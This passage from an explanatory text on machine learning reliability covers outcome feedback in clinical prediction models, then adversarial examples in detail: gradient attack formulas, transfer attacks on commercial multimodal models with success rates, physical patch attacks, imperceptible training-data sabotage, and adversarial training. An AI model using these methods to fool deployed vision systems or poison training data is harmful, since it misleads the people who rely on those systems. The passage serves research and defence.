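A change in AUC therefore means little without knowing who received treatment before and after. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means in a simple case with two kinds of patient, where the hospital used to treat both alike and now treats only one:

| Treated before the model | Treated now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
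|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and they use many more facts about each patient, so they can't simply read the answer from a table like this.

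### Measuring the feedback

There is little field evidence on how strong these effects are. The radiotherapy, ECMO and sepsis examples are hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues' figures come from simulations. The pneumonia records suggest that care can turn a high-risk group into a low-risk one, but doctors based that care on their own judgement, not a model's predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues say that few intensive care models have improved patient outcomes, which could mean that the models are poor, that staff ignore them or that the available treatments don't help much.

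A low AUC could mean that a model works badly in new hospitals, or that staff acted on its warnings and prevented the cases it predicted. Ordinary performance data usually can't show which. In the 2023 version of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this problem about an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. Recording how often staff follow a model's advice would help, because if they rarely follow it, successful treatment is unlikely to explain its errors.

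A model's operator can sometimes observe how people respond to its predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* considers a company that predicts traffic and can observe how many drivers in a sample of n changed route because of its predictions. If m of them did, the response rate is m/n, and the paper uses this rate and the sample size to calculate an upper limit on the model's error after people respond. This count is difficult to obtain because the company has to know why each driver changed route.

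The most reliable test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign some hospitals or teams to use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. This measures benefit or harm directly, even if the model's accuracy changes. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a model is cheaper, but other policies may have changed at the same time. Trials can take years, as Balcarcel and colleagues note, and the model may be out of date by the end.

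Another approach is to predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. For the pneumonia patients, a model would estimate the risk of death if the patient were sent home and the risk if the patient were admitted to intensive care. Randomised trials provide the best data for such a model. Ordinary records can work if they include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which is hard to verify. They must also include enough patients who received each treatment, and the pneumonia records probably contained few asthma patients whom doctors had sent home.

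## How can changes too small to see fool an image classifier?

An attacker who wants a classifier to make a mistake can often cause one by changing an image so slightly that nobody would notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for the smallest change that would make the network choose a particular wrong label. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the typical change was less than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale that computers use for colour. The researchers called these altered images *adversarial examples*.

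Random changes do far less harm than changes designed to fool a network. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, two of the networks misclassified about 1.6% of unaltered test digits. Changing the pixels by a typical 6% of the range from black to white, in a pattern designed to fool the networks, made them misclassify every digit. Random noise about five times as large made them misclassify only 4% to 5%.

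Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because it would have produced a large generalisation gap. These networks classified every training digit correctly and more than 98% of test digits. Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate halves of the data, and found that changes made to fool one network raised the other's error from about 2% to between 5% and 8%. When they enlarged the changes to typically 10% of the pixel range, the error rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size left it below 3%. Changes that exploited accidents in one network's training digits should not have affected a network trained on other digits. Even linear classifiers, which are too simple to memorise much, had adversarial examples.

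### Measuring the size of a change

There are several ways to measure a change against the perturbation budget ε. A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The two most common measures of a change δ are:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one number by half its range, or all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 steps each. Both budgets are standard for CIFAR-10, and the usual one for ImageNet is ℓ∞ 4/255 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Other budgets limit how many pixels the attacker may change, or confine the change to one patch of the image.

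None of these measures closely matches human vision. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel greatly changes many of its pixel values, but few people would notice. A numerically much smaller change to a clear sky might be visible. The budgets are conventions that let researchers compare results, so a claim that a model resists attack means little if the budget isn't given.

### The one-step attack

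Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a simple linear model is enough to produce the effect. Such a model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each input by up to ε can raise the score most by increasing every input with a positive weight and decreasing every input with a negative one:

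δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ)

Each input then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total is:

change in score = ε · m · n

A common input size for ImageNet models is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store:

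aligned change: 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

In logistic regression, a change of 5.9 in the score is enough to take a prediction from 95% to 5%.

If each number instead goes up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of n. If all the weights are the same size, it is:

random change: √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015

Random noise of the same size would move a prediction of 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A change aligned with the model's weights has √n times the effect, where n is the number of pixel values. Here that is about 390 times, even though no pixel value changes by any more. An ordinary test set contains many images with camera noise, but this noise almost never lines up with a model's weights, so a high test score isn't evidence that the model can resist this kind of attack.

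A neural network has no single weight for each input. It does have a gradient, which shows how a small change to each input would raise or lower the loss J. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights so that the loss falls. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so that the loss rises:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

This *fast gradient sign method* takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image. On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 raised one neural network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

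The formula is exact for logistic regression but only approximate for a neural network, because the gradient changes as the image changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were significantly less linear in the direction of this attack than in random directions. A single large step can therefore miss changes within the budget that would fool the network.

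### Repeating the step

An attacker can do better by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe this iterated attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y))]

Here α is the size of one step. The clipping keeps the total change within the budget, so with a budget of 8/255, a number that started at 100 stays between 92 and 108. Mądry and colleagues' version, *projected gradient descent*, starts from a random point within the budget. They use it to approximate the maximum in the formula for worst-case risk, since nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network.

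The attacks described so far are *untargeted*, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. A *targeted* attack tries to produce a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that label. Kurakin and colleagues tried both kinds on Inception v3, a network that correctly classified about 78% of their samples of ImageNet photographs. With a budget of 8/255, the one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 30%. An iterated attack targeting the label to which the network gave the lowest probability reduced its accuracy to zero.

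### Robust accuracy

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried, within a stated limit on how much the input may change. A successful attack proves that the model can be wrong about an input, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker, and testing with a weak attack can make a model seem much more robust than it is.

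Sometimes a model withstands an attack only because its gradient is hidden. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 model. Once they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack measured the model's weakness much more accurately.

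Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth tries random changes, without using gradients, and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. An image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. They applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

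AutoAttack is now the usual test. *RobustBench* (2020) uses it to rank models, and also invites attacks designed for a particular defence. Without these, developers could tune their defences to AutoAttack's four standard attacks, much as they can overfit a test set by using it repeatedly. The test is hard even for models trained to resist attack. By Bunzel's figures, those on RobustBench had an average robust accuracy of 53% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 47% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

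A low score doesn't necessarily mean an attack would succeed in practice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple software can detect nearly all the images AutoAttack has altered. That helps a developer who runs such software, at least until attackers learn about it and look for changes that fool both the software and the classifier.

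### What an attacker needs to know

Gradient attacks need the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model. An attacker who has the weights has *white-box* access. An attacker with *black-box* access can't see inside the model but may be able to send it images and observe its answers. The fourth attack in AutoAttack works this way, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

An attacker may not need to query the target model first. In *attack transfer*, an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. The attacker makes the image using a substitute model with known weights, then submits it to the target. (Lipton's "transferability" refers instead to accuracy in new settings.)

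The linear example suggests why this can work. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size as the first, and their signs agree for 60% of the inputs. A change designed for the first model pushes the second model's score in the intended direction on 60% of the inputs and in the opposite direction on the other 40%. The net effect is a fifth of the full 5.9, or about 1.2. This is still nearly 80 times the effect of random noise, and a budget five times as large would restore the full effect. Models trained for the same task seem to have a lot in common. Goodfellow and colleagues made images to fool a neural network and then showed them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 85% of the time.

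An attack often transfers much less well to a model with a different design, because it can overfit to the substitute model it was built on. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) attacked one image classifier, ResNet-50, and tested the altered images on another, ConViT. A standard iterated attack fooled ConViT 13.7% of the time. When they searched for a change that also worked on copies of the image seen from slightly different angles, the success rate rose to 49.3%. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attack was poor.

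### Commercial models

The weights of large commercial models that accept images are secret, so transfer is the natural way to attack these models. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 others chosen at random, then altered each of the first 1,000 so that five open models would represent it much as they represent its partner. The changes were limited to 16/255, four times the standard limit for ImageNet.

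In August 2026, the researchers asked five commercial models to describe the altered photographs in no more than 25 words. The attack was meant to make each model describe the partner photograph instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the model's description of the altered photograph with its description of the partner and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a success, which roughly means that both descriptions have the same main subject.

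| Model | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

Chance matches between the photographs probably explain very little of this. In a related test with the same scoring rule, on six slightly older commercial models, the weakest attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time. The threshold is generous, though, because GPT-4o was told to ignore fine details. The success rate would be lower if the attacker needed an exact description.

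The comparison between companies is also less clear than it looks. Both attacks succeeded more often against Claude and Gemini than against the GPT-5.6 models, but the new attack succeeded roughly twice as often against the GPT-5.6 models as the earlier one did. Some of those models' apparent resistance came from the weakness of the earlier attack, and a future attack might narrow the difference further.

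Nobody tested whether people could see the changes. Jia and colleagues say the altered images look close to the originals, but they report measurements for only three of them. The typical change in those three was about 7 steps out of 255. Their average structural similarity (1 means identical) was 0.77, which suggests a careful viewer might notice something odd. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same budget in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. They call such changes imperceptible, but they too illustrate this with sample images.

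OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the August test, and these may be harder to fool. But the researchers didn't need access to the five models to make the images, so someone could try the same images on a new model as soon as it came out. Ordinary image processing may not protect models much either. In a smaller test on the six older models, JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 86% to 80%.

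### Printed images and physical objects

An attacker who can't send a file directly to a model has to get the change past a camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3. These are its accuracies with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
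|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterated, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterated, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst on printed images, probably because it relied on subtle patterns that printing and photography destroyed. Each row comes from a sample of about 100 images, so its figures could be off by about 10 points, but the one-step attack clearly still worked on printed images.

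An attacker can also design changes that still work after an image is printed and photographed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed the ordinary attacks, both one-step and iterated, and the model classified the photographs correctly. Changes designed using the model's predictions on photographed prints reduced its accuracy to zero in many cases, but they worked poorly on the digital files. Because an attack can work on files and fail on photographed prints, or the reverse, tests on files alone don't show how a camera-based system would do.

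Changing the lighting can fool a model without altering the object. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) filmed everyday objects under specially designed light for several seconds at a time. OpenAI's original CLIP misclassified a smaller share of the video frames than two other models of the same type did.

Other attacks use a conspicuous patch instead of an invisible change. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, designed patches to stop models from locating a person in an image. They tested six object detectors and five small vision-language models, with full access to each. The patch was a square half as wide as the person, which would cover about 8% of a box drawn around someone three times as tall as they are wide. To separate the effect of the pattern from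 that of covering part of the body, they counted only images in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square. In those images, the patches caused failure rates of 18% to 78% across the detectors and 9% to 58% across the vision-language models.

How a model fails may matter as much as how often it fails. The detectors that failed most often usually reported no person at all. Three of the vision-language models instead nearly always marked the wrong place, so the software that receives their output would have no sign that anything was wrong. Liang, Luo and Yuan added the patches to the images digitally, so these figures don't include any loss in the patches' effect from printing, folds in clothing or changes in distance.

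Complete products can be harder to fool than the models inside them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems that read road signs for cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work in every frame as the car approaches. An attack that hid the sign in 90% of frames would hide it for 20 frames in a row only about 12% of the time, if each frame were independent. An attacker who wanted the system to detect a sign that wasn't there might need to succeed only briefly, because the system would then store the false sign.

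## Why do these errors exist, and are people immune to them?

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes fool networks. One explanation is that networks are almost linear, so tiny changes to many pixels add up. Another is that the changes alter patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. A third is that the set of images a network would classify as cats is so large that every image is close to one in the set. The answer affects which remedies might work. Better training could remove a flaw in the network, but if the errors come from predictive patterns in the data, training for accuracy alone will keep producing models that depend on those patterns.

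### Near-linear behaviour

Iterated attacks, which take many small steps along a network's gradient, are much stronger in practice than attacks that take one large step, as the tests on Inception v3 showed. If the network were almost linear, the two would be nearly equally effective. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take the strength of iterated attacks as a sign that a network's curvature matters too, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

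A recent theorem shows that near-linearity can still be enough by itself to cause these errors. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The theorem covers networks with two possible labels and random weights, as before training. For any large enough image, a single step along the gradient changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step (its ℓ2 size) depends on the network's design but not on the size of the image. An image made of 150,528 numbers, each around 1, has a length of about √150,528 ≈ 388. Images with higher resolution are longer, so the step becomes smaller relative to the image as the resolution rises.

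The proof depends on the gradient staying almost constant. The network's output is a number whose sign gives the label. With high probability, that number is at most a in size, and the gradient at the image has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so the output keeps changing at a rate of at least 2C/3. Following the gradient over that distance changes the output by at least:

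(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the output changes sign. A more technical version of the argument covers a single straight step.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that don't widen much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function (the operation that makes a network non-linear). The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, a very common choice, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it. The biggest limitation is the random weights. An untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so changing one isn't really an error, and training could in principle remove the weakness. Still, the theorem shows that an untrained network can be this sensitive, and patterns in the data can't explain that.

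### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of the weakness does come from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, they measure how well the feature predicts the label, both normally and after an adversary has made the worst change allowed:

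usefulness = E[y · f(x)]

robust usefulness = E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)]

A *non-robust feature* has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. The lender's number a is an example. After scaling, a and b both have a usefulness of 1, but an adversary who can change each number by 0.02 reduces b's usefulness to 0.98 and a's to −1, so that a points to the wrong answer for every applicant. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two. Unlike a shortcut, which stops working in other settings, a non-robust feature may predict the label on all ordinary data and fail only under attack.

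If networks use such features, an adversarial change should contain real information about the class it targets. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then labelling it as that class. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "frog" after an imperceptible change made the network classify it as a frog. They trained a new network on these images, whose labels look wrong to people, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

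One version of the experiment used random targets. In the other, each class always had the same wrong target. For example, all dogs became frogs and all frogs became horses.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

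Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the ImageNet subset, which has nine broad classes. The fixed-target result is lower but more convincing, because a network that relied on what people see would have learned to call every frog a horse and would score close to zero on ordinary images. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned the faint patterns in the altered images, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

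Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to remove non-robust features, keeping only the features that an attack-resistant network relied on. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without attacks, though its training included no attacked images. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had good accuracy without attacks but almost no resistance to them.

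Non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same features. The researchers trained five network designs on the images with fixed wrong targets. The designs that learned most from those images were also the most vulnerable to attacks made on the original network.

It is less clear why people don't use these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human vision may not be sharp enough, or that people can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Discussion and Author Responses*, acknowledge that some models may not learn a feature even if it is useful. Perhaps only certain kinds of network can learn the features responsible for adversarial examples.

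### The critics' replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a problem with the random targets. An attack towards "aeroplane" might make an image very slightly bluer, which is a feature people can see. With random targets, nothing else visible is related to the label, so a network can learn from this small trace. Goh trained a simple linear model that could use only robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the images with random targets, well above guessing, so visible features explain part of that result. It scored only 6.8% after training on the images with fixed targets, so the problem does not undermine that version of the experiment, which is the more convincing one.

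Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran designed image changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others trained in the same way from different random starting weights.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the altered images | Accuracy if the wrong labels count as right |
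|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A new network trained on examples from the attack designed not to transfer learned nothing about the target classes. It learned to label frogs as horses, as a person would have from the same data.

Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple linear rule can resist any change of up to 0.9. After a network had trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so fitting the wrong labels seems to have caused the weakness.

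Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed features were the only cause. They also pointed out that the attacks from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that didn't transfer, as their explanation predicts. Both sides accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. This matters for defence, because a network prevented from fitting wrong labels could still use non-robust features.

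The relabelling experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. Nakkiran notes that someone who could imperceptibly alter every training image, while leaving the labels correct, could make the trained network give a wrong label of their choice. Based on the figures from the original CIFAR-10 experiment, this would work 43.7% of the time.

### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues measured the range of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random coloured noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. After repeating this many times, they calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the images' main directions of variation, the effective dimension is:

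effective dimension = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

This equals 1 if all the images lie along a line, and 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, if they vary equally in every direction.

The effective dimension was about 3,060 for a standard network with an ordinary accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of zero, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A different method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was larger on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. The images that CLIP matched to a description of a bedroom had about as many dimensions as those it matched to a string of meaningless letters, and both sets looked like noise.

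People probably accept a wider range of images than the figure for photographs suggests, since they also recognise sketches and grainy pictures. But the standard network calls random noise a cat with over 90% confidence, which people wouldn't do.

Few points are far from a set that extends in nearly every direction. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid and an image consists of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Each direction in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is therefore at a squared distance of about 3,052/6 ≈ 509, almost as far as a second random image would be. If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls to about 50. But changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit for attacks, moves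 it a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified model shows why a set with more dimensions is closer, but its distances are still too large to explain real attacks.

The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its sets of images had and the further those sets lay from random images. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had an effective dimension of about 250. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the sets for deer, dogs and horses had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and people could recognise some of the animals in the images. In another, with a robust accuracy of 43%, the set for every class had more than 1,300 dimensions and the images were unrecognisable.

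This correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension makes a network robust. Nearly all of these networks were trained to resist attack, which may have lowered the dimension as a side effect. Testing the causal claim would require reducing the dimension directly and seeing whether attacks became harder. The two measurements also aren't independent. The search starts from noise and stops once the network is confident, so if a network is confident about images very close to noise, its samples will vary in almost as many directions as noise does. A short distance can therefore produce a high dimension, as well as the reverse.

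There is other evidence that networks accept images that people wouldn't. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images while keeping a network's answer the same. The network labelled every image correctly with almost complete confidence, but a second network got only 49% right. In a pilot test, five people also did worse than the first network. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, made no difference. This is consistent with the very high dimensions of the network with a robust accuracy of 43%.

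These explanations are partly compatible. Near-linearity could explain why a tiny change has a large effect, and shared features could explain why the same change works on several networks. Salvatore and colleagues say that researchers have reached no consensus. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives another explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

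### Can the same changes fool people?

If adversarial changes contain real features of the target class, they might affect people a little too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Their 38 participants saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second before random patterns replaced it, then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, each with an added stage that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is large enough to notice.

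People made more errors on the altered images than on the originals. Adding the same changes upside down, which hardly affects networks, caused fewer errors. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, appear to report the same data and put the difference between the two kinds of altered image at 4 to 9 percentage points.

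Elsayed and colleagues also ran a test in which neither label was correct. For example, people briefly saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Across the test, people chose the label the image had been altered towards more than half the time, so the changes had done more than make the images harder to see. People with unlimited time usually identified the altered images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which the networks lacked, may help people resist the changes when they have time to look.

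Veerabadran and colleagues found a very small effect on people even without a time limit. They made two copies of a photograph that showed, for example, neither a cat nor a truck, altered one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked people which looked more like a cat. With a budget of 2/255, people chose the expected copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget, but even at 16/255 they made few errors when asked what an image showed.

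Experiments with other kinds of adversarial images, many of them obviously artificial, have given conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict how a machine would label such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and networks agreed only weakly, and that their agreement fell almost to chance after controls for factors such as the choice of images and labels. Some participants had apparently guessed from superficial features such as colour.

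### Attacks made on robust networks

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's brain, so an attack on people has to be designed on a network and then tried on them. If the network is a poor substitute for human vision, people will seem more resistant than they are. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to alter images in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. People saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories.

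When the images were changed within an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the results, because showing the images for anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

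These changes were much larger than those in most attacks on networks. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, a budget of 30 would alter each number by about 20 steps out of 255. It also took changes about twice as large to affect people as to affect a similar robust network. It's debatable whether someone who sees a cat in such an image is making a mistake, because the change may have added enough of a cat to alter what the picture shows. Either way, robust networks seem to respond to some of the same features as people.

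### Images that divide robust models

A robust network might still classify unfamiliar images very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet models. They used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of the models gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

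| Basis for predicting a person's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on pictures designed to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four models, on pictures designed to divide the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust models, on all the pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority view of the other people, on the pictures in the first row | 85.0–86.8% |

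The scores near 50% result partly from the design. The two models behind each picture make opposite predictions, so whenever one matches a person's choice, the other doesn't. The average across the four models must therefore be about 50%. An individual model could still have scored much higher. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. None of the real models stood out like this, even on pictures that all ten people agreed on.

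The 17 other models are a fairer comparison because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to design the pictures. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models that resisted attacks best were no closer to people than the rest.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a model's answers only for images very close to ordinary photographs. A model can therefore share some of people's sensitivities and still place the boundary between two categories differently. They add that individual people may have their own weaknesses, which would be hard to find. The search for each picture tested up to 11,000 candidates on the models, far more than a person could reasonably judge.

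## Can a model be made robust to attack, and at what cost?

The main defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has already altered. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the model with the lowest worst-case risk:

min over f of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

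The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the most harmful change δ to each input, and the developer solves the outer one by choosing the model. In the lending example, a developer using adversarial training would choose Model B.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between approximations. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual procedure for CIFAR-10:

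1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of projected gradient descent, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower its loss on the altered images, then start again with the next batch.

The attack has to start again each time the weights change, because alterations that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones. Each round of training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Developers often add a term for the loss on unaltered images, so they can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up.

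Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls significantly. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the developers of the most robust models add tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic ones.

### The record on CIFAR-10

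In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's list had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. The best undefended model scores 99.5% on ordinary images, 5.9 points higher. The robust model uses MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network to remove small variations in its internal features.

The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced:

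| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

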